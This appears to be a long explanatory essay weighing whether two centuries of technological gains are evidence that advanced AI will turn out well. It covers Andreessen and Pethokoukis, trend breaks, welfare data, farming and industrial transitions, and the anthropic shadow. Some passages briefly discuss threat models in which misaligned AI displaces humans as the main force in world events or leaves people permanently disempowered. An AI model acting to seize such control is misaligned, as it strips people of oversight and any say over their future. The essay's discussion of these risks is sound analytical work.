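# Whether past technological progress is evidence that advanced AI will turn out well

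## The argument from past progress and what a trend break would mean

According to the argument from past progress, advanced artificial intelligence will probably improve human life because new technology has on balance done so. Over the last two centuries, technology has made most lives longer, safer and richer. Most people who reject the argument accept these gains but doubt that they are much evidence about the effects of machines that might take over the thinking and work people have done until now.

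The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Babington Macaulay asked on what principle we should expect only deterioration ahead when we have only improvement behind us. James Pethokoukis, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, starts from this question in *AI*, an essay for The Dispatch. He grants that past performance guarantees nothing but calls it "not a bad starting point for analysis", a modest claim that is hard to dismiss.

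"Advanced AI" can mean several things. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a narrower definition, limited to systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Much less capable AI could still be transformative if it were cheap and widely used. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution such as a company or a government, pursues what people want.

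### The argument in premises

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, gave a version of the argument with nearly every step on show. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Intelligence is good for people. He takes it as the best-supported finding of social science that "human intelligence makes a very broad range of life outcomes better", from income and health to resolving conflicts.
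2. Intelligence also built the modern world. It is "the lever that we have used for millennia", and without it we would still be subsistence farmers in mud huts.
3. AI gives people more of it, a chance to "profoundly augment human intelligence".
4. People stay in charge. AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology".
5. Fears about new technology have a poor record. Every technology that mattered set off a moral panic, and the fearful overlooked "the far greater upside of most – all? – new technologies".
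6. So AI will make nearly everything we care about better.

That list contains two inferences. The first, in premises 1 to 3, is the causal argument that intelligence produces good outcomes and AI supplies more intelligence, so AI should produce more good outcomes. The second, in premise 5, is an extrapolation from earlier inventions and the alarm they caused. Both depend on premise 4. Extra intelligence helps people if it works for them, and the history of electric lighting is relevant to AI only if AI stays under its owners' control, as a lamp does.

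Andreessen defends premise 4 by arguing that AI is mathematics and code. He says it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is the weakest part of his essay, because a chess program is not alive either, and it still plays to win. In critical notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen promises AI tutors of infinite compassion and then, a few pages later, insists that AI is only code. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it doesn't refute the premise, since a program without feelings might be perfectly controllable. People can observe whether AI systems stay within their owners' instructions without first settling what "alive" means.

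Andreessen held much the same view three years later. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), a conversation published in June 2026, he maintains that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it.

Pethokoukis is more careful about scope. He classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that makes many industries more efficient and enables further inventions, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. He writes that each earlier wave unsettled societies and caused unexpected problems, but also raised prosperity, longevity and opportunity. He sees little reason to think that AI will be "different in kind anytime soon".

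Pethokoukis concedes that superintelligent systems would be "a discontinuity unlike any seen before", because they could supplant human effort across the whole economy, where computers only assisted it. His reassurance covers AI only up to some level of ability. Writing around 2025, he thought the prevailing mood was that superintelligence would come later rather than sooner, but added that nobody really knows. A reader who expects it soon could agree with nearly everything in his essay without accepting his bet.

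### Two ways to reply

One reply, the mixed-record reply, is that the record is thinner or more mixed than it looks. Jacobs argues throughout his notes that anything looks wonderful if you list its successes and leave out its failures. This criticism applies even more to a later piece, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023), which pairs each human problem with the invention that solved it: starvation with the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops), darkness with electric lighting, and pandemics with vaccines. A list built that way leaves out technologies that created problems. Jacobs also asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, why those people are missing from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old technology scares that Andreessen recommends. Andreessen does admit that many technologies have led to bad outcomes,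 but he doesn't say which ones.

The manifesto itself supports the "thin" half of the complaint. It opens with a passage by Marian Tupy, who notes that our species is 300,000 years old, that people foraged for the first 290,000 years, and that progress stayed painfully slow even after farming began. Living standards took off in the eighteenth century. By Tupy's own dates, the period of rapid improvement makes up less than a thousandth of human history.

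The other reply, the changed-conditions reply, is that the whole record is accurate, but the gains had a cause that AI may remove. Until now, human intelligence has driven events, and institutions have needed human work: armies needed soldiers, firms needed employees, and treasuries needed people with earnings to tax. On this view, technology turned out well for people largely because people were in control and everybody needed their cooperation. Similarly, a tenant's thirty years of on-time rent are little evidence of what will happen the month after the tenant loses the job that paid for it.

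Better statistics on health and income could answer the mixed-record reply, or strengthen it. They can't answer the changed-conditions reply, because they all come from before the conditions changed. Answering that reply requires an argument about what made technology good for people and whether that cause will still be present. The two replies are also in slight tension, since a critic who says the record is poor has less need to explain why it was good.

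Pethokoukis answers the changed-conditions reply by arguing that new technology spreads slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, the internet took about fifteen years to transform commerce, and he expects bottlenecks and regulation to slow AI as well. If he is right, people will keep their place in the economy for a good while and can deal with the downsides as they emerge. That extra time would be valuable, but slow adoption doesn't show what will happen once AI has spread widely.

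### What counts as a trend break

A trend break is a lasting change in the direction or speed of a long-run pattern, large enough that extrapolating the earlier pattern would mislead. A small increase in economic growth would not meet this definition. Pethokoukis puts long-run forecasts of American growth at about 1.8 percent a year and thinks AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. At the top of that range, the economy would be 26 percent larger after ten years, compared with 20 percent at the old rate, so extrapolating the old trend would still have been roughly right. He also discusses a scenario from the Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson in which machines replace scientists, their ideas produce better machines, and growth reaches about 30 percent a year. After ten years the economy would be nearly fourteen times larger, and a forecast based on the old trend would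 be useless.

Some economists doubt this scenario. Benjamin Jones, whom Pethokoukis quotes in reply, points out that 25 years of such growth would require AI to improve human welfare about a thousandfold, more than all earlier inventions combined. Dietrich Vollrath adds that people whose incomes rose that fast might just work less.

The speed and direction of progress can change independently. Growth could explode while life for most people keeps getting better, or it could stay ordinary while people slowly lose their say over events. So someone can expect a trend break without being pessimistic. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand human abilities to unimagined heights, which is clearly a break in speed. He is still optimistic because he thinks people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Karnofsky expects a more unsettling break.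 If transformative AI arrives this century, he gives at least even odds that humans as we know them will soon afterwards no longer be the main force in world events. He does not think even that would automatically be a disaster, since the new main force could be misaligned AI or digital people, meaning minds that run on computers.

An optimist who accepts a trend break, though, can no longer draw much confidence from past progress. The optimism needs another basis, such as a belief that people will keep control or that builders will solve alignment. Andreessen cites the record of technology and also predicts a takeoff, without addressing this difficulty. Optimists who want to avoid it can hope for what the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called "the long, good time", which Pethokoukis describes fondly. In that future, no break occurs, and capable machines that never become superintelligent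 help people for generations.

### Three ways for the future to be much worse

People often use words like "doom" for several different bad futures. Human extinction is the simplest to describe. Lasting disempowerment is a state in which people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. They might still live long and comfortable lives on whatever the systems or institutions in charge chose to give them. Andreessen describes something close to this when he objects that a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals farmed by the state. A third possibility is survival at very low welfare, in which most people's lives are bad because they are hungry, sick or under constant coercion, and whoever holds the resources has no reason to spend them on anyone else.

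A temporary setback can be horrible without amounting to extinction, disempowerment or survival at very low welfare. A world war or a great epidemic can kill tens of millions of people and depress living standards for a generation, but the survivors keep most of their knowledge and some ability to act on it, and they rebuild. After extinction, nobody is left to recover. After disempowerment, people remain but lack the means to recover, because nobody needs their work and they have no votes or weapons that count. Survival at very low welfare is the hardest of the three to tell from a setback, because in its first years it might look just like one. But while a famine ends when the harvests return, misery that follows from a stable arrangement of power ends only if somebody can change that arrangement.

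Existential catastrophe is the usual term for human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent and severe disempowerment or misery. A century of misery followed by recovery would not count, however terrible it was for the people who lived through it.

These distinctions affect what the historical record can be evidence of. Pethokoukis defends growth as a goal by citing the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow. Their broader index of welfare, which includes life expectancy, leisure and inequality, is very closely correlated with income per person across 134 countries. Such an index would register extinction or mass misery, but it could miss disempowerment for years, because people might be richer and healthier than ever when they lost the ability to decide anything.

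### Which cases is AI like?

Forecasters often begin by asking how similar cases turned out. The cases they treat as similar are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. Perhaps millions of startups exist and hardly any end up like Google, so the starting probability is tiny, and she has to show what makes her company different.

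With AI, the problem starts a step earlier, because people disagree about which reference class it belongs to. Suppose one forecaster classes AI as a new technology, reviews a hundred earlier technologies, and judges that ninety-five did more good than harm (the numbers are invented). She starts with a 95 percent chance that AI will too. A second forecaster classes AI as a revolution in production and finds two clear cases, farming and industry. Two cases are barely enough for a base rate, so he starts close to "don't know". A third classes AI as the arrival of a more capable species, looks at how the existing species fared in past cases, and starts out pessimistic. All three know the same facts about AI. Working forecasters disagree along similar lines.

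A starting probability can depend heavily on how the question is described. Karnofsky shows this in a related case, his claim that ours may be the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on what counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. But civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and spacecraft. If we assume that it will launch a stable, galaxy-wide successor at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, and that the launch is what makes a century important, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. The choice of description therefore changes the probability ten-thousandfold before we consider any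 evidence about AI. Karnofsky's own estimate, 15 to 30 percent, is still more than a hundred times higher than 1 in 1,000, and he accepts that specific evidence has to justify the difference.

Some critics think "new technologies" is the wrong class, whatever number it yields, because it includes things as different as ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas. All of these increase somebody's ability to do something, but that tells you little about whether the something is good. The critics call this a bucket error, which means putting separate things into one mental bucket and then reasoning as if they were the same. People who think technology is bad make this error as well as people who think it is good. Enthusiasts also tend to count nuclear and chemical weapons separately, as "weapons", which raises the average of the technologies that remain. AI would fit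 under "weapons" or "new kinds of mind" about as well as it fits under "technology".

Defenders of the broad class can reasonably reply that "technology is usually good" can work like the rule that lying is wrong. People know that rule has exceptions, but it is still useful because it makes them ask for strong reasons before they decide they have found one. The rule about technology may be a similarly useful check on people who are quick to see the dark side of anything new. Some defenders go further and say that the broadest class is the only honest one for a machine that nobody has built yet, since anyone who picks a narrow class such as "self-replicating weapons" has already assumed the point in dispute. They are right about that danger. But more cases improve a forecast only if the new case resembles them in the respects that matter, and we would learn nothing about a machine that can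 outthink its owner by adding more ploughs. The rule of thumb is still usable as a starting point, which is all Pethokoukis proposed.

Even a favourable starting estimate doesn't settle what to do about AI. Someone might put the chance of a very good outcome at 90 percent and the chance of catastrophe at 10, agree that AI will probably be the best technology ever, and still find the risk intolerable because the catastrophe couldn't be undone. Pethokoukis thinks that holding AI back for such reasons would be like banning the gene-editing tool CRISPR out of a comic-book fear of genetic superhumans. The comparison works if the risk from AI is as remote, but someone who puts it at 10 percent doesn't think it is.

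## What the long-run record of welfare shows

A favourable starting estimate for AI rests on statistics about how long people live, what they can afford and whether they can read. Child deaths are the clearest case. In societies thousands of years apart, about half of all children died before they grew up, according to estimates collected in Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), by the economist Max Roser. In Sweden, which founded the first national office for population statistics in 1749, 40 percent of children died before the age of 15 between 1750 and 1780. The share was about half in Bavaria, and skeletons suggest the same for Iron Age Mallorca. The average across 17 hunter-gatherer societies is 49 percent. The share has since fallen in every country, and the worldwide figure went from one in four in 1950 to about 4 percent now.

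Estimates of how many children died in periods as distant as the Iron Age are uncertain, but Roser offers a check that doesn't depend on skeletons. If the average couple has four children and all of them survive to have families, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past had more than four, yet the world's population grew by only about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so a great many children must have died. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, who gathered most of the historical figures, think their mortality numbers are probably too low, since record-keepers often left out dead infants and small bones decay quickly.

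Life expectancy is the number of years a newborn would live if death rates at each age stayed as they were in the year of birth. In 1800 the world average was below 30 and probably no country exceeded 40, according to Our World in Data's *Twice as long*. The average was still only 32 in 1900 but reached 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. That is slightly higher than in Norway in 1950, then the healthiest country in the world. Fewer child deaths explain much of the rise, but people also live longer at every later age. Interruptions to the rise include the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the AIDS epidemic in Africa and COVID-19. The world has still not fully recovered from the losses of the pandemic, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026).

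Literacy rose from about 1 in 10 adults in 1820 to 87 percent in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries ago, only 1 in 10 adults could read*. The early figure is uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rate*, some old surveys counted anyone who could sign a marriage document as literate, and researchers estimated literacy in Europe before 1800 from book production. But counting people who could only sign their names overstates past literacy, so that error understates the gain.

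### Poverty, and how much depends on the definition

Extreme poverty is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as poor. *Global extreme poverty*, by the economic historian Michail Moatsos, starts with the cheapest combination of foods that supplies 2,100 calories a day with enough protein and fat. Moatsos scales up that cost to cover some vitamins and minerals, then adds housing, clothing and heating. Anyone who can't afford the total counts as extremely poor. He sets a separate line for each country and year, so he doesn't have to guess what a modern dollar would have bought in Bengal in 1850.

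By this measure, the share of people in extreme poverty, meaning they couldn't meet their basic needs, fell from 76 percent in 1820 to 10 percent in 2018. It took 136 years to fall below half, 45 more to halve from there, and only 13 more to halve again, by 2014. The number of extremely poor people hardly changed, from 757 million to 764 million, while the population grew more than sevenfold, by over six billion.

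Moatsos gives his own estimates for 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades in every region. The choice of poverty line also matters a lot. In another paper, Moatsos (2022) used the cost of a healthy diet and found that about 31 percent of people, or 2.4 billion, were poor in 2018, three times the figure from the usual dollar-a-day method. On a cautious version of this line, the share of people who were poor still fell by a factor of about 2.4 over the period he studied, but the number of poor people more than tripled. Whether poverty has fallen can therefore depend on which measure we use. The share is more relevant to the argument from past progress because it is the probability that a random person was poor.

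In *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel (2023) reject the claim that about 90 percent of people lived in extreme poverty before the nineteenth century and that welfare began to improve only with the rise of capitalism. They object that national income figures poorly measure whether people could get essential goods. That is a reasonable objection, since a peasant family's own vegetables never passed through a market. Sullivan and Hickel look instead at wages, human height and death rates since the sixteenth century, and conclude that the spread of capitalism made many people worse off and that recovery came late. If they are right, part of the later gain was a recovery from harm that earlier economic change had caused.

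Progress on poverty and child survival has slowed in recent years. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about 1 in 10, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, and the rate hasn't changed since 2019. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, puts the rate at around 60 percent in 1950. He also calculates that it would rise to about 15 percent by 2050 if each country stayed on its current path, partly because populations grow fastest in the poorest countries. The death rate among children under five has fallen 60 percent since 1990, but the annual decline dropped from 3.9 percent between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5 percent since, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). In 2024, 4.9 million children died before the age of five. The slowdown doesn't cancel the earlier gains, but someone who extrapolated the poverty trend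 in 2013 would have been too optimistic about 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Almost all the improvement came in the last two centuries, a period that accounts for a larger share of human lives than of human history. Roser cites an estimate that about 117 billion people had been born by 2020, 102 billion of them before 1850, so about an eighth of everyone who ever lived was born during the period of rapid gains. But these people all lived through the same episode, so their good fortune doesn't amount to billions of independent tests of what technology does.

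### What the skeletons of early farmers suggest

Some critics think that believers in progress measure it from a period so bad that later life looks good by comparison. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, cites Mark Cohen's view that city dwellers in Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history. Verdoux prefers to compare modern people with hunter-gatherers, and he believes that health and quality of life declined for about 12,000 years after farming began.

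The evidence for a decline comes mainly from bones and teeth. Archaeologists estimate height from the length of limb bones, and height reflects both genes and childhood nutrition. When a small child is badly ill or underfed, tooth enamel can stop forming for a while, which leaves a permanent pit or groove. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes such defects in Indian skeletons from the period when agriculture emerged there.

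Farmers were often shorter than the foragers before them. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes an emerging consensus that both diet and disease were causes. Early farmers ran a higher risk of famine and ate a narrower range of nutrients, and settled life exposed them to more infections.

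Some researchers interpret the skeletal evidence differently. In some places height stayed level or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a growing body of research in which foragers and farmers differed less than the classic studies suggested, and the mix of changes varied by region.

Genetic differences are a bigger problem for comparing the heights of foragers and farmers. In much of Europe, farming arrived with migrants, so the two populations may have differed in height even on the same diet. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict height, and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that predicted height dropped sharply with the transition to agriculture. Some of the decline in height may therefore be genetic rather than a sign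 of worse health.

Genes for height can't explain grooves in the teeth, but the grooves are hard to interpret because of what anthropologists call the osteological paradox. A child who dies quickly of a disease leaves teeth without grooves, while one who survives it may have grooved teeth. More grooved teeth in a graveyard can therefore mean either that more children fell ill or that more of them survived.

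The child mortality figures also count against the bleakest view of farming. Nearly half of hunter-gatherer children died, almost exactly the same share as in later societies, although Verdoux calls the hunter-gatherer existence remarkably healthy. The comparison is rough because the forager data come mostly from modern groups, who often live on marginal land. Early farmers in many regions probably ate worse and fell ill more often than foragers did, but there is little evidence that a larger share of their children died.

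Karnofsky came to a similarly mixed view in *Has Life Gotten Better?*, a series of blog posts. He thinks life has clearly improved since the Industrial Revolution, but he finds no clear trend in the thousands of years before that, going back to the start of farming. He also doubts that foragers' lives were idyllic, because violence seems to have been common among them and women often had low status. If he is right, people kept inventing things for most of recorded history, from iron tools to the printing press, without making the average life much better. One likely reason is that the population grew when food production rose, which left little extra food per person.

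### How long British workers waited

Industrial Britain is a better test because it left wage books and death registers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while wages, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 percent. Most of the difference went to the owners of capital. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Wages then caught up, growing faster than output per worker from 1840 to 1900. This came too late for many people, since someone who started work at ten in 1790 was 60 by the time the pause ended.

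Other historians dispute the size of the pause. Gregory Clark, using different price data, finds larger and earlier gains for workers, while Charles Feinstein's figures are close to Allen's. The estimates depend heavily on how historians price rent and clothing, and on how they treat unemployment and the earnings of women and children, for whom records are thin. Historians also disagree about the cause. Britain spent more than twenty of those years at war with France, and its population was growing fast. Optimists argue that this growth might have pushed wages down if there had been no factories to employ the extra people. On that view, the machines prevented a decline, and wages stagnated for other reasons.

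Higher wages would not have fully made up for poor health in the towns. In the 1830s, life expectancy in Britain's large provincial towns was about 30 years, roughly ten years below the national average. Crowding and filthy water killed children in particular. Army records suggest that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than men born just before them. But armies tend to attract men with no better options, so if civilian jobs improved, recruits may have been shorter because taller, healthier men stopped enlisting.

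The towns became much safer later in the century. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump. The city built a new sewer system over the next two decades, and Parliament passed a major Public Health Act in 1875. Defenders of industry note that large cities had been deadly since Roman times and that poor families had always put their children to work. Factories did not create these conditions, though they drew far more people into such places.

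### Did the big transitions hurt the people who lived through them?

Critics of the argument from past progress generalize from these two cases. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, comparable to farming and industry, then history is not reassuring, because both of those revolutions harmed most of the people they first affected. These critics accept that the long-run benefits were enormous, but argue that a person alive during the change had little reason to care about descendants who would eventually be better off. The bad period lasted roughly 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry, so AI might bring a much shorter one, but it could still be severe. They also warn against taking comfort from AI's early benefits, because farming brought more food at first and factories brought jobs and cheap goods, and the worst effects came later.

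The claim has exceptions. Vaccines, clean water and infection control helped people almost at once, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles arguably did too. The critics explain this by saying that some inventions help people directly, while others increase what an organisation can produce or how many people it can command. The second kind tends to benefit people who are already powerful before it benefits everyone else. The gains from a power loom, for example, go first to the mill owner. This distinction seems broadly right, though it is easy to draw in hindsight. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the same system might design vaccines and also replace the researchers who design them.

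There are several good objections to the claim. Electricity and the telephone spread fairly smoothly and were useful to customers straight away, even though they changed society about as much as steam did. Governments today also have offices that try to anticipate the effects of new technology, which did not exist in the Neolithic or in 1780. Other critics dispute the exceptions. One objection is that sanitation could do harm where it arrived before better farming, because more children survived than the harvest could feed. That is possible for some places and periods, but the evidence falls far short of showing that sanitation caused most modern poverty, and extreme poverty fell fastest in the same decades as child deaths.

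The claim's main weakness is that it rests on only two cases, and the evidence for one of them comes mainly from skeletons. Two delays, one of ten thousand years and one of a hundred, are too few to predict a third. The claim still works as a rebuttal to optimists who cite the Industrial Revolution, because they have to count the hardship of the 1830s along with the prosperity of the 1950s. Advanced AI may turn out well only for the great-grandchildren of the people alive when it arrives.

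### Whose welfare counts

All the statistics so far leave some people out, and those enslaved in America are the obvious historical example. In 1793 Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin, a machine that pulls cotton fibre away from the seeds. Doing this by hand was so slow that the kind of cotton that grew well inland had hardly been worth planting. The gin saved a great deal of labour, yet it strengthened slavery, because it sped up only the cleaning. Cotton became hugely profitable, and since it still had to be planted and picked by hand, planters wanted more people to force into the fields.

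The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Natural increase accounts for most of that growth, and slavery was already profitable in tobacco and rice, so the cotton gin was not the only cause. But cotton kept slavery lucrative and spread it across the Deep South, where traders and owners forcibly moved around a million people. Cheap cotton clothes were one of the real gains for British families, but a measure of welfare that covered only British consumers would have left out the harm to enslaved people in America.

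Farmed animals are a much larger omission if their suffering matters. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. That is about ten for every human alive and roughly ten times the number in the early 1960s. Estimates for farmed fish run from about 80 billion to 170 billion a year. Chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks, so many fewer are alive at any one time, but most spend those weeks in crowded sheds, and breeders have selected them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. The technologies behind this kind of farming, including antibiotics, selective breeding and automated feeding, all work as intended.

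How much moral weight to give a chicken is a question that data can't settle. Someone who gives animals no weight can ignore these numbers, but anyone who gives a chicken's suffering even a small fraction of the weight of a person's might conclude that the last century made the world worse overall. In both cases, technology made one group richer by helping it use another more effectively, and the second group had no say. That pattern should worry anyone who thinks AI could leave most people without a say, although it doesn't show whether AI will.

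### What the gains can't tell us about their cause

People who agree on the numbers still disagree about what produced them. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), a United Nations summary, credits decades of investment in immunisation, newborn care and nutrition for the fall in child deaths since 1990. Mahler credits bursts of rapid economic growth, as in China and South Korea, for much of the fall in poverty. Hickel concludes that "progress appears to come from progressive social movements." In *The expansion of capitalism led to a deterioration in human welfare* (2022), a press summary of his paper with Sullivan, he points out that welfare began to improve in northwest Europe in the late nineteenth century and in the global South in the mid-twentieth, which were also the years of the labour movement, socialist parties and decolonisation.

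His timing argument has the same weakness as the one he attacks. Vaccines, schools, trade unions, fertiliser and voting rights for ordinary people all spread during roughly the same period, so the fall in child deaths coincides with all of them. A narrower study, such as a trial, can show that a particular vaccine saves lives, but not why governments paid to vaccinate poor children.

The welfare record is evidence of long-run gains for humans and of some very uneven transitions, but it would look the same whether knowledge or bargaining power was the main cause. The changed-conditions reply depends on which it was, because it assumes that ordinary people's bargaining power helped to produce the gains.

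## How much a record without catastrophe can prove

The welfare statistics also leave out disasters that could have happened but didn't. A man who drives home drunk every Friday for a year without an accident has a perfect record, but most people would still refuse a lift from him. Drunk drivers get home safely on most nights, so we would expect roughly fifty safe trips whether the habit is very dangerous or only slightly dangerous. A record without any other kind of rare disaster is hard to interpret for the same reason.

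### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 80 years ago. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without nuclear use would be about 45 percent, so our record would be unremarkable. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 92 percent. It falls to 5 percent, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis, only when the risk reaches about 3.7 percent a year. The record therefore rules out only risks above that level, which would make nuclear use within a century about 98 percent likely or more.

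To estimate a probability from such a record, we need a prior, a belief about the risk before we look at the evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every yearly risk between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely at the start. After *n* years without the event, his rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens next year. With 80 quiet years, that is 1/82, or about 1.2 percent. The chance of getting through another 100 years is 81/181, so the chance of at least one war in that time is 55 percent. Keeping the yearly risk at 1/82 for all 100 years would give 71 percent, but each further quiet year would be a reason to lower the estimate.

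Other priors give quite different answers from the same 80 years:

| Belief before 1945 | Chance of war next year | Chance of at least one war in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1 in 82 | 55% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that favours extreme values | 1 in 162 | 33% |
| As if someone had watched 10 earlier years and counted one war | 1 in 90 | 53% |
| As if someone had watched 1,000 earlier years and counted one war | 1 in 1,080 | 8% |

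The evidence greatly lowered the estimate of the pessimist in the third row, who started at 1 in 10, but barely changed that of the optimist in the last row, who started at 1 in 1,000. Critics of Laplace's rule are right that in cases like this the answer depends mostly on the prior. The uniform prior is also hard to defend here, because someone who held it in 1945 would have been 99 percent confident of a nuclear war within 80 years. To choose a better prior, we need evidence other than the same quiet years, such as how deterrence works or how close the Cuban missile crisis came to war.

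The answer also depends on when the count begins. If we include 1945, there has been one nuclear war in 81 years, and Laplace's rule gives a 2/83 chance of another next year and an 80 percent chance of at least one in the next century. It may be right to exclude 1945 because only one country had the bomb, but that is a judgement about which cases are comparable, and it lowers the forecast for the century by 25 percentage points. We have no years of experience with superintelligence, so *n* = 0 and Laplace's rule gives one half, which is just the prior.

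### Can survivors trust their own history?

Most nuclear wars would leave people to write about them, but extinction would not, so anyone who studies history lives in a world where it hasn't happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this leads survivors to underestimate deadly risks. In their simplest model, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the rest. Only 50 of the 550 planets with people, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The people on those 550 planets would put the risk at about 9 percent instead of 50, too low by a factor of 5.5.

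As the chance of surviving an event falls towards zero, the error in estimating its risk from history grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly kill everyone. They had mainly natural hazards in mind. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years, because we wouldn't be here. One way round this is to use evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids.

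In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose we add 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 5 percent per period. After ten periods, people remain on about 630 of the safer planets but on only two or three of the dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should put the odds at about 250 to 1 that it is one of the safer ones.

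Thomas accepts that, among worlds with the same true risk, survivors see too few eruptions. He argues that the evidence from survival cancels this bias, so the observed frequency is still a fair guide to the true one. This is because, once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance of having survived them all depends on how deadly eruptions are, not on how often they happen. He compares this to flipping a coin near a dog that sometimes barks at heads. If the dog stays quiet, the number of heads is still the right way to estimate the coin's bias.

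The dispute depends on whether somebody was bound to be here to ask the question. Thomas imagines a researcher who picks ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he picked people who were still alive. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, it would be good evidence. Max Tegmark and Bostrom, in a 2005 note in *Nature*, treated our position as more like the first case, because observers always find that their planet has survived, however often such planets are destroyed. Thomas seems to have the better argument, since nothing guaranteed that the Earth would produce observers. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could never have observed the alternative, but he should still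 suspect that they missed on purpose.

If he is right, a clean record is only as informative as a run of coin flips, and 80 flips are still consistent with a wide range of risks. Nuclear war is a poor example of the anthropic shadow in any case. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a popular essay that says our luck is unlikely to continue, cites estimates that an all-out war today would kill around 70 percent of people, which would leave billions alive to record it.

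### Natural hazards and invented ones

Our survival as a species gives a much longer record. In their 2019 paper *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million at the higher risk and about 10 percent at the lower one. Based on the longer history of the genus *Homo*, the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

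These bounds cover natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors lived through those too. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also tested models in which intelligent life can evolve only after a long quiet period, and found that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the result much. The bounds fit other evidence, including how long mammal species usually last.

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses humanity's 200,000-year survival to estimate that the chance of natural extinction is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year. As the paper notes, this bound doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, because our ancestors never faced them. The same calculation with 80 years, about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, gives a bound of about 1 in 35 a year. Our long survival of earthquakes and plagues is therefore a good reason not to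 worry much about natural extinction this century, but almost no reason to trust a newly invented machine, whose record starts at zero.

### Has war really declined?

The record of war is longer than that of nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about whether it shows improvement. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries. By his figures, war killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people in the world each year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, and fewer than 1 in the early twenty-first century. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine raised the death rate in the early 2020s, but it stayed far below the level of the early 1950s.

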